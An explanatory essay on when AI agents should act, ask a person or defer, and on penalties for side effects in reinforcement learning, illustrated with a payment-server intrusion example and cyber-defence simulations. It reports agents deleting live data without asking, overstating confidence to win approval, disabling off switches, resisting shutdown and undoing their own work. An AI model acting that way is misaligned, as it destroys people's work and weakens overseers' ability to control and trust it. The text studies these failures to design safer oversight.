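If p is the probability that the alert is right, asking a person has a lower expected cost than doing nothing when 300,000p is more than 500, so when p is above about 0.17 per cent. Asking also has a lower expected cost than isolating the server at once when 100,000p is less than 39,500, so when p is below 39.5 per cent. When an alert is 9 per cent likely to be right, the agent should therefore ask, which lowers the expected loss by $26,500 compared with leaving the server running, its best choice if it could not ask.

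The range is this wide because $500 is tiny compared with the cost of either mistake. It narrows when the answer takes longer. If the delay costs $300,000 instead of $60,000, asking is best only between about 0.8 and 11.6 per cent. At $355,000 the range disappears, and the agent should use the single threshold of 10 per cent again.

The calculation also depends on the engineer's judgement. If the engineer approves everything, the company pays for isolation whether or not there is an intruder, and asking costs $40,500 + $160,000p. That is more than isolating at once would cost, whatever the probability of an intruder, because the company also pays for the question and the delay and learns nothing from them.

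### How good the person has to be

Most engineers asked to approve an agent's action are neither always right nor certain to say yes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a criterion for choosing between a person and a machine. It uses the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are.

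Suppose that the engineer overlooks 10 per cent of real intruders and isolates 20 per cent of healthy servers. Asking then costs $8,500 + $222,000p, and it is the best choice only when p is between about 3.1 and 25.8 per cent. When the alert has a 9 per cent chance of being right, asking this engineer still costs less than isolating at once ($28,480 against $49,000). During a wave of attacks that makes the same alert right half the time, asking costs $119,500 and isolating at once costs $90,000. The company should then let the agent act alone, even though the engineer and the detector are as accurate as before.

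### Acting first and asking afterwards

The agent can also isolate the server and ask at the same time. Suppose the engineer takes an hour to answer and an hour offline costs $5,000. If the alarm is false, the company loses $5,500, including the engineer's time. If it is real, the company avoids the $60,000 of extra theft. The expected loss is $5,500 + $135,000p. This is lower than the expected loss from asking first when the chance of an intruder is above about 7.7 per cent. It is also lower than the expected loss from isolating the server until morning without asking, unless the agent is almost 99 per cent sure there is an intruder.

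An agent usually shouldn't wait for permission to take an action that is quick to reverse. It should ask before deleting anything, because an engineer's answer after the deletion would come too late to save what was lost.

When nobody answered, LookOut waited a while, apologised and disappeared. That is fine for a calendar, but an agent guarding a payment server needs a better plan. In the example, the delay has already cost $60,000 if the threat is real, so isolation can now prevent $340,000 of harm rather than $400,000. The threshold for isolating without an answer is therefore $40,000 divided by $340,000, or about 11.8 per cent. If the probability of a real threat is 20 per cent, an agent that does nothing by default has a higher expected cost than one that isolates.

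### Learning which cases to hand over

When an agent is unsure, the person it asks may be just as unsure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) makes this objection to handing over cases based on a model's confidence. The person's time may do more good on a case where the model is fairly confident but the person would do better.

*Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposes "learning to defer", which trains a model on the results of the whole system. In a common version, the training loss is the model's own error when it keeps a case, and the person's error plus a fixed penalty when it hands the case over. The model thus learns to hand over cases where the person's error is lower than its own by more than the penalty. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) uses a classifier to make predictions and a "rejector" to decide whether the classifier or the expert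 should answer.

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020) applies the idea to antibiotic prescriptions. The model learned to decide for the patients on whom doctors did worst and to leave the rest to the doctors. As the share of patients left to doctors rose from 45 to 85 per cent, the model's advantage on the remaining patients grew. The reduction in ineffective treatment rose from 2.0 to 3.1 per cent, and the reduction in second-line drug use from 20 to 29 per cent.

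The researchers could fully observe the outcomes, as the paper's title indicates, but companies rarely can after a containment action such as the PHP shutdowns. Engineers can learn more easily from repairs if they can reproduce the fault on a test copy and try several responses.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of language-model agents on simulated household tasks. They returned each run to the same point and compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert and stopping. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 per cent and stopping was best in 48 per cent. More accurate risk estimates did not help, because a correct estimate of failure doesn't show whether anyone can prevent it.

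They then trained a controller on the results of each choice and tested it on 300 new tasks, with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the helper. It handed over 35 per cent of tasks and had a success rate of 45 per cent, compared with 48 and 37 per cent for a controller that went by failure risk. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where help made less difference.

### One engineer, several agents

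The cost of asking also depends on how many others are waiting for the engineer. If two other agents are ahead in the queue, the answer may take three hours instead of one. If the harm grows steadily, that delay costs $180,000. At a 20 per cent chance of an intruder, asking then costs $64,500, while isolating at once costs $60,000. The agent should therefore ask only if the engineer is free, and otherwise isolate at once. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise treats the cost of handing over a case as varying with the experts' workload.

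*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who answers their questions. In each period, an agent can search existing records for missing information, work on other parts of its task or submit a question. The company pays for each search, interruption and answer, and for each period a task remains unfinished. The paper proves that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others.

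They also find that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, since the answer may arrive while it works. It can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent investigating the payment server could ask the engineer at once, search the installation logs while it waits, and cancel the question if it finds the new supplier's reporting tool.

One method for coordinating questions estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. In the model, every answer is correct and the system has an accurate estimate of how likely a search is to succeed. These assumptions are optimistic for a security incident.

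### Rules for when an agent must ask

Most operators will not calculate expected losses for every action, but they can set an approval threshold, the point at which an agent must ask a person before it acts. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent asks if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a limit. An operator can also base the threshold on the type of action or how much of the system it could damage.

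| Rule based on | Works best for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Frequent decisions whose outcomes people check | The agent is overconfident or wrong about its target |
| Type of action | A few plainly dangerous commands | A harmless-looking command does damage |
| Reversibility | Deletions, payments, public messages | The action is reversible but costly while it lasts |
| Blast radius | Shared servers and networks | The record of dependencies is incomplete |
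| Spending | Purchases and extra capacity | The damage doesn't appear on the bill |

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that a model should ask a person first when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error), assuming the person's answer is always right. If an error costs four times as much as a question, that threshold is 75 per cent. Using this rule requires a reliable estimate of the model's chance of being right.

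Researchers tested eight models on decisions such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-nano passed half its decisions to a person when the stated accuracy was about 91 per cent, while GPT-5-mini did so only at about 53 per cent. Swapping models may therefore change how often an agent asks, even if its instructions stay the same. Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason more raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 per cent. A smaller model trained to calculate when to ask got almost every choice right, but its score fell to about 84 per cent when it wasn't told the likely accuracy, which agents on live systems seldom know.

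Reported confidence is even less reliable if the agent gains from overstating it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for winning approval, which depends on the confidence they report, so they have an incentive to misreport it. A probability based on checked results of earlier actions avoids this problem. Such a probability would still have failed at PocketOS if the agent believed the deletion would affect only staging.

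Rules based on the type of action don't depend on the agent's confidence. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks a list of forbidden actions, allows a list of safe ones and sends everything else to a person. Broad categories produce too many questions, and narrow ones take a lot of work to maintain. The lists can also be wrong. The command `prisma migrate diff` wiped a live database in July, but it would have looked like a safe comparison.

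A crude rule can catch mistakes that an agent misses. In one test in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions were to archive a single file and then permanently delete a whole folder of documents. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made.

Such a rule can sometimes let the agent proceed without asking a person. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This cut over-correction by about 72 per cent. A version that switched on only when the conversation showed signs of trouble did about as well, at 74 per cent.

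Reversibility is hard to classify. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) counts an action as exactly restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent's operator can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The paper's experiments show why a backup may not be enough. Restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later edits, and removing a database table can destroy a row that someone has added since. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI assistant's help, his ratings matched the project's draft ratings for only 75.

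Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where different rules would have required approval. Asking before every write would have caught 18 of 29 identifiable attack actions, but it would also have meant 1,895 questions in 1,209 harmless runs. Adding a check for whether the agent might be leaking data it had read would have caught all 29 with nine more questions. The 11 extra catches all depend on treating web visits as possible leaks. The runs came from general tests of agents rather than from work on servers.

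Isolation easily passes a reversibility test but still costs the payment company $40,000, so reversibility cannot replace an estimate of harm. It works better as one factor in how sure the agent must be before acting. If the only available response were deleting the environment, at a cost of $200,000, asking would be best when the agent's confidence was between about 0.4 and 76.7 per cent. For isolation, the upper limit is 39.5 per cent. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses reversibility this way, so that a level of doubt acceptable for a reversible action can require a person's decision for an irreversible one.

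A blast-radius rule would stop an agent from isolating a Hyper-V server as readily as a laptop, but only if someone has recorded which virtual machines the server hosts. Spending limits are the easiest to enforce but probably the least useful here. No spending limit would have stopped Grigorev's agent from running `terraform destroy`, because deleting servers lowers the bill.

People can also pre-authorise an action, which means approving it before an incident for stated conditions. A company might let its agent isolate the payment server for up to an hour whenever the chance of an intruder is above 8 per cent. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate authority by approving rules instead of individual decisions. Pre-authorisation removes the delay of asking during an incident and gives people time to think about the costs, but they have to foresee the situation.

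### When a clean record is long enough

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent system for scientific computing that still needs approval for its riskier changes. Its developers would stop requiring approval for a kind of action only after seeing evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction, which leaves open how much evidence is enough.

An agent that has taken n actions of one kind without doing harm could still have a true rate of harmful actions above zero. If that rate is ε and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n actions is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the record cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence, which is 0.99 per cent for 300 actions. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet had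 a particular complication estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of patients, which gives 1 per cent for 300 patients.

Whether a 1 per cent rate of harmful actions is low enough to drop approval depends on how much a harmful action costs. If asking the engineer costs $500 and the engineer would catch every harmful action, approval saves money when the rate of harmful actions multiplied by the cost of one exceeds $500. At 1 per cent, the company can drop approval if a harmful action costs less than $50,000. If one costs $5 million, the rate has to be below one in 10,000, and showing that would take about 30,000 actions with no harmful ones among them.

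Companies often settle for too little evidence before letting an agent act without approval. Taneja and Weber, who built an approval gate at the company Pheo, criticise the flat rule of ten clean approvals in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026). Ten clean actions cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9 per cent. A company that tolerates a 5 per cent failure rate needs to see 59 clean actions in a row, and one that tolerates 2 per cent needs 149. Because a rejection resets the count to zero, they estimate that an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time would need 965 approvals on average to reach 149 in a row. An agent that failed once in 1,000 actions would need only about 160.

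The actions also have to be comparable and independent. Three hundred restarts of one service with the same memory leak are closer to one trial than to 300, and they provide no evidence about deletions. Changing the agent's model arguably restarts the count. Small risks also accumulate. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 100 actions has a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

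Taneja and Weber point out that a record collected while people still approve each action measures how often things go wrong under review, whereas the company needs to know how often they will go wrong without it. If engineers correct bad proposals, the agent's record looks clean because of their work. The company should therefore count every rejected or edited proposal as a failure, even if nothing broke. This count still leaves out mistakes that no one has noticed yet.

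An agent usually can't build a long enough track record to justify taking an irreversible action without asking. A deletion that saves 20 minutes but risks 1,000 hours of work is worthwhile only if mistakes are rarer than one in 3,000, and an agent would need about 9,000 deletions without a mistake to show that. Taneja and Weber always require approval for 13 of their 33 kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to access rights. Making the action reversible is often more practical than waiting for such a record. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator treat some changes as reversible if the agent saves the earlier state first and the software confirms the copy before the change goes ahead. If the copy fails, the agent has to ask.

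## Designing rewards that charge an agent for disruption

An agent can follow an action threshold that an operator calculated in advance, or it can learn how to act through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries many actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a number called a reward after each one. Over time it learns to favour the actions that bring the highest total reward. It avoids disruption only if disruption lowers its reward, so the designers have to decide how much reward to subtract for it.

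### A weighted sum

The simplest reward of this kind is

reward = harm prevented − λ × disruption

where λ (lambda) is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose again that isolating the payment server costs $40,000 and, if there is an intruder, prevents $400,000 of the $500,000 that a theft would cost. Each year the server sets off 100 weak alerts, of which 2 per cent are real, 10 moderate alerts (20 per cent real) and 5 strong ones (80 per cent real). A well-trained agent isolates the server whenever the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by $400,000, exceeds λ × $40,000.

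| λ | Alerts on which the agent isolates | Disruption per year | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All 115 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million | −$1.4 million |
| 1 | 15 moderate and strong | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | +$1.8 million |
| 4 | 5 strong | $0.2 million | $1.6 million | +$1.4 million |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When λ is 10, the agent never acts, but when λ is 0.1, it isolates the server on every alert and leaves the company $1.4 million worse off than if it had never acted.

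If the designers have counted every cost in dollars, λ, the weight on the disruption penalty, should be 1. But a reward may mix units, such as attacks stopped and minutes offline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that λ then also has to convert one unit into the other, so nobody can tell the right value by inspection.

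Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that a single step can skip the safe range. Here, designers who start at 10 and lower λ by 2.5 each time would miss the best values, which are between 0.2 and 2. At 2.5 the agent still ignores moderate alerts, and at zero it isolates on every alert.

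### Capping the disruption

Designers can instead tell the agent to prevent as much harm as possible while keeping expected disruption within a cap. With a cap of $300,000 a year, the agent would isolate on all five strong alerts, which costs $200,000, and on a quarter of the moderate ones.

A cap on disruption and a weight on it can produce the same behaviour. Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, which is the weight per unit of disruption that gives the weighted problem the same solution as the capped one. Here that weight is 2, because isolating on a moderate alert breaks even at λ = 2. Managers will probably find it easier to agree on a cap of $300,000 a year than on a λ of 2.

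The two designs behave differently when conditions change. If strong alerts become ten times as common, an agent with λ = 2 isolates on all 50 of them, while an agent with the $300,000 cap reaches its limit after seven or eight and has to let most of the attacks continue. A cap that is too generous leads the agent to isolate too often. At the original alert rates, an agent with a $1 million cap uses $600,000 on the moderate and strong alerts and the remaining $400,000 on ten weak ones, each of which costs $40,000 to prevent $8,000 of harm on average. A cap alone doesn't penalize disruption below it, so it makes sense to charge for disruption as well as capping it.

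Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the operator will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 5 per cent and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions offset one harmful one. In a test on 300 programming tasks with a 5 per cent target, the method accepted harmful changes in 5.0 per cent of cases, but it solved only 14.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 29 per cent without the penalty.

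This method requires measuring the harm after each action, but a company may never learn whether isolating a system was necessary. It also assumes that the agent's fallback action is harmless, which is false when the fallback is to wait while an intruder is present. Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run average.

### Limiting the worst outcomes

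Suppose isolating one server always costs $90,000. Isolating another costs $40,000 but has a 1 per cent chance of bringing down a second system, which would cost a further $5 million. The expected cost is $90,000 in both cases, so neither a weighted sum nor a cap on expected disruption distinguishes between them. A company that could not survive a $5 million outage would want its agent to prefer the first option.

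One remedy is to limit the probability of a large loss, for example by forbidding any action with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of costing over $1 million. This rules out isolating the second server, but it treats a $2 million outage and a $50 million one alike. Another is to cap the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss across the worst few per cent of outcomes. The worst 5 per cent average $90,000 for the first server and $1.04 million for the second, because a fifth of the second server's worst outcomes are the big outage.

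Training an agent to respect such a limit is difficult because the agent rarely encounters the outcomes that matter. If it isolates the second server 100 times in simulation, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never sees the outage. If the people who built the simulation didn't know about the dependency, the outage never occurs in the simulation.

The designers must also decide which losses the limit covers. If it covers all losses, it pushes the agent to isolate servers on weak evidence. Suppose the payment server has a 3 per cent chance of an intruder, so that thefts make up three-fifths of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. If the agent leaves the server running, each theft costs $500,000 and those worst outcomes average $300,000. If the agent isolates it, the company pays $40,000 every time and each theft costs a further $100,000, so the worst outcomes average $100,000. The agent would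 therefore isolate the server even when the chance of an intruder is well below the 10 per cent threshold. If the limit covers only disruption, the agent can satisfy it by never acting against intruders.

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) makes a related objection to agents that avoid variable outcomes. In its example, one action always leaves a person better off, but an agent that penalises variance never chooses it, however small the penalty. Such an agent cannot distinguish the losses it causes from losses that would have happened anyway.

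### Charging for costs nobody listed

All the rewards described so far require designers to list what the agent might disrupt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes side effects as a stand-in for harm to others, which is what people want to avoid. It suggests that side effects may have more in common across tasks than the tasks themselves do. For instance, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. If side effects are this similar across tasks, one general penalty might cover many disruptions that the designers did not list.

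*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that should remove a computer virus without deleting files unnecessarily. The paper defines the reward as the task reward minus β times a measure of how far the world has moved from a baseline state. The weight β has the same role as λ.

An older measure penalizes the agent if it can no longer return to the baseline. This penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. On a server, an agent that had already erased one log file could delete the database without further penalty.

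Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability measures how many states the agent has put out of reach, and by how much. Reachability runs from 0 to 1:

R(x; y) = expected value of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps needed to get from state x to state y by the best route, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If y is unreachable, R is 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s, compared with the baseline b:

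d = average over s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Suppose the payment server is either connected or isolated, and either has its records or doesn't, which gives four states. Isolating the server, reconnecting it and deleting the records each take one step, and nothing can restore the records. Let γ be 0.9.

| State to reach | From normal operation | After isolation | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
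| Connected, with records | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Isolated, with records | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Connected, without records | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Isolated, without records | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Isolation lowers two of the four scores, by 0.1 and 0.09, so the penalty is 0.19 ÷ 4, or about 0.048. Deletion lowers two scores by 1 and 0.9, for a penalty of 0.475. The penalty for deletion is ten times as large, although nobody told the agent that the records were valuable. But neither penalty includes the sales lost while the server is offline, unless the designers include lost sales in the state description.

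*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures disruption in terms of goals rather than states. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, extra goals it doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect on goal i after taking action a in state s.

penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

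scale = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

reward = task reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

Dividing by the scale makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designers suspect that they have got the task reward wrong.

The auxiliary goals can be random. In one small simulated world, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which suggests that most goals depend on the same things. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task. Finishing ends the run, which reduces the reward it can still earn for every auxiliary goal to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent earns 1 − λ, which is negative.

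### The choice of baseline

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. The first baseline was the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a diner. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. With this baseline, agents with either of the newer penalties therefore took the plate off the belt, which researchers call interference. On a production system, such an agent might stop an engineer from retiring an old database.

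The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. It gives the agent no reason to stop the diner, who would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can cause offsetting, where the agent undoes what it was rewarded for. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. Several of the agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A containment agent with this flaw would isolate a server, collect its reward for stopping the theft and then reconnect the server to the thief.

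Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for lifting a vase and gains nothing by putting it back. This comparison alone misses delayed harm, because by the time a dropped vase hits the ground, the fall is already part of the baseline. The designers therefore simulate what would follow from the action and from inaction, and compare the results.

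In the 2018 tests, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting when the researchers combined it with relative reachability or attainable utility. In the four-state containment example, however, the agent receives a penalty of 0.048 for isolating the server and another 0.048 for reconnecting it, but no penalty for each further hour the server stays offline. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the penalty would be 0.048 at every step until the agent reconnected the server, which is closer to how the company's losses grow.

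Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues revised their advice two years later in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close it. An agent that opened a firewall port to collect evidence would likewise have no reason to close the port. The paper instead recommends a baseline of inaction from the start, and proposes preventing offsetting by rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done.

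Lindner and colleagues accept the door example but not the remedy. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the harm done by staying in the finished state. Some tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after its task is over has a reason to resist shutdown. On the payment server, a reward for every minute without theft would favour leaving the server isolated indefinitely. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that lets an agent clean up after itself without undoing its own work. The question remains unsettled, and the 2025 paper *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* still uses the stepwise version.

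### Why these penalties work against containment

The inaction baselines are meant to keep an agent from changing what would have happened without it, but a containment agent's job is to change it. Stopping an intruder is interference in the same sense as taking the sushi off the belt, except that the operator wants the intruder stopped.

Suppose an intruder will wipe the payment server's records at the next step unless the agent cuts off access, in which case the intruder will give up. If the agent does nothing, the server ends up connected and without records. The table gives two versions of the penalty in the four-state example. The first counts only lost reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues do. The second also counts gains, as Turner and colleagues do, but leaves out their scaling.

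| Action | No attack, losses only | No attack, any change | Attack, losses only | Attack, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate the server | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.523 |
| Delete the records | 0.475 | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the agent is penalized 0.523 for saving the records from the intruder, the same as for destroying them when there is no intruder. A large enough task reward can still outweigh this. But if the designers give the same reward for each attack stopped, the penalty will be highest for stopping the attacks that would have destroyed the most, so the agent will ignore those first as the penalty weight λ rises.

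The zeros for deletion are more worrying because they let the agent delete the records during the attack without penalty, on the grounds that the intruder would have wiped them anyway. If deletion also gets rid of the intruder, it scores better than isolation under both penalties. Krakovna and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 in an example about a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill the coffee inside, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it while driving. Lindner and colleagues warn that inaction is a poor baseline for any task that needs continuous control.

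Armstrong and Levinstein had described a more extreme form of the conflict. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, an AI with a strong enough penalty on impact won't help to deflect it, because saving the planet is an enormous effect. Their solution uses two AIs that each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each acts as if the other were switched off, so that the laser would miss regardless of its answer. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is running, which agents on the same company network could easily do.

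### Possible repairs

Designers could exempt the effects that the task requires. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving an AI's output out of the penalty, but admit that nothing then makes the output itself safe. The exemption is hard to define for containment, because isolating a system to stop an intruder also cuts off its customers. Exempting isolation would therefore exempt the disruption to customers too. To exempt only the effect on the intruder, the agent would need to know whether there is an intruder.

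Penalizing only lost options reduces the penalty for saving the records from 0.523 to 0.048. Turner and colleagues also penalized gains because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps more options than one that accepts it, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage resistance. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 tests with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not. A penalty on losses alone would also miss an agent that gave itself wider permissions on a production system, because the agent would be gaining options.

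A more promising repair is to charge only for harm that the action itself causes. *Counterfactual harm* subtracts λ times the expected harm from the expected outcome. If there is an intruder, isolating the payment server leaves the company $360,000 better off, so it does no harm on balance. If there isn't, it does $40,000 of harm. With p as the chance of an intruder, isolation is worthwhile when

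$400,000p − $40,000 − λ × $40,000 × (1 − p) > 0

The threshold is 10 per cent when λ is 0, about 18 per cent when λ is 1 and 55 per cent when λ is 10. It stays below 100 per cent however high λ goes, so the agent still isolates a server that it knows an intruder controls. Under the simple weighted sum, the agent would not isolate even that server if λ were above 10.

The calculation requires a model of what would have happened otherwise, which companies can seldom check after a containment action. It also lets the company's gains cancel its losses. If the designers count harm separately for each person, isolation counts as harming the shops that lose sales, even when the theft is real.

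*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the rate of harm against a reference action or an existing policy, so the comparison need not be with doing nothing. A company could use its standing procedure as the baseline, such as blocking the unfamiliar address and calling an engineer, and penalize the agent for any additional disruption. Lindner and colleagues also suggest a baseline designed by experts, but caution that writing one takes time and isn't always feasible. With such a baseline, the agent would be penalized for deleting the records if the standing procedure would have saved them.

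Finally, the designers can set a separate penalty for outages of each named service, so that the agent loses more reward for an hour without card payments than for an hour without internal reports. This option handles containment best, because the agent can stop an attacker without penalty unless a listed service goes down. But it loses the main advantage of a general penalty, because the designers again have to think of every harm themselves.

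### Damage in places nobody measures

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases but not for its toxicity. The AI chooses the reaction that produces the least waste, which may be the most toxic. No value of the penalty weight λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

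An agent penalized only for minutes offline will rebuild a payment server in ten minutes and lose the records on its disk, rather than keep the server isolated for an hour while someone examines the disk. If the penalty covers only its own company's downtime, the agent may prefer a block that moves the disruption to a supplier.

Simulating the future can also mislead the agent. Turner and colleagues' simulations assume that the agent does nothing after the action being judged. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent could then plan a jump but not its landing. If an agent disconnected a server and planned to reconnect it in an hour, the simulation would leave out the reconnection and overstate the disruption.

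### Larger worlds and language models

The early experiments used worlds small enough for a computer to examine every state. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impossible for a company's network. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tried their method on SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. They report that a single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks and avoid many side effects.

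Krakovna and colleagues' results from the same year are more mixed. They rewarded an agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, but only those that would also have been possible by default. In a box-pushing puzzle too large for the exact method, an agent trained with an approximate version caused about one side effect per run, compared with three without the extra reward. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, found that researchers still faced theoretical and practical problems even in defining low impact. It also warned against simplifying a problem until its difficult parts disappear, a fair criticism of gridworlds that include a harmless "do nothing" action.

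According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language model agents by testing finished agents. An exception is *RLVP* (2026), which trained language models on system administration and customer service tasks. Agents rewarded only for results learned to solve the tasks but broke rules, such as a requirement to read a setting before changing it. Penalizing each violation brought violations close to zero while success rates stayed high. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold without significantly changing the success rate. But the model rarely solved that benchmark's tasks with or without the penalty, so the result can't show whether the penalty would make a capable agent less useful.

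*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that penalising side effects made agents less helpful as well as less harmful. Its agents work in software teams and receive requests for favours, some of which can harm an absent team. The penalty cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of requests that the agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, and the success rate of the colleagues who asked for help fell by the same amount. The study also tried automatic tests that reported what the agents' earlier changes had broken. The results suggest that this feedback helped agents to keep granting favours, but in safer ways.

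## Simulation studies of cyber-defence agents that pay for disruption

Researchers have trained many agents with rewards that penalize disruption, mostly to defend simulated networks. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps or more. Companies would not let an agent learn by trial and error on a production system, because it would take healthy servers offline in many of those steps.

In the usual experiment, an attacking program tries to spread from machine to machine. The defender sees partial evidence of the attacker's actions and chooses one action at each step. After a fixed number of steps, often 100, the run ends and the network returns to its starting state. Some simulators also include programs that act as ordinary users. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, collect advice from a workshop of 25 specialists from universities,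 industry and government. They warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic, because nobody in the simulation loses service.

### What a restore costs in CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2 began as a competition and is now a standard test for these agents. Its network has 13 machines in three sections: five user machines, four enterprise machines (including the defender's own) and four operational machines. The attacker's goal is to disrupt the operational server, but firewalls force it to go through the user and enterprise sections first.

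The defender can do nothing, monitor the network, analyse a machine, remove malware, set up a decoy or restore a machine to its original state. Counting each target and type of decoy separately, it has 145 possible actions. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, give the reward for each step as

reward = −0.1 × (compromised hosts − 1) − compromised servers − restore − 10 × impact

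Here "restore" is 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker carried out its disruptive final action. The formula ignores one compromised host, presumably because the attacker starts with one. The best possible reward is zero.

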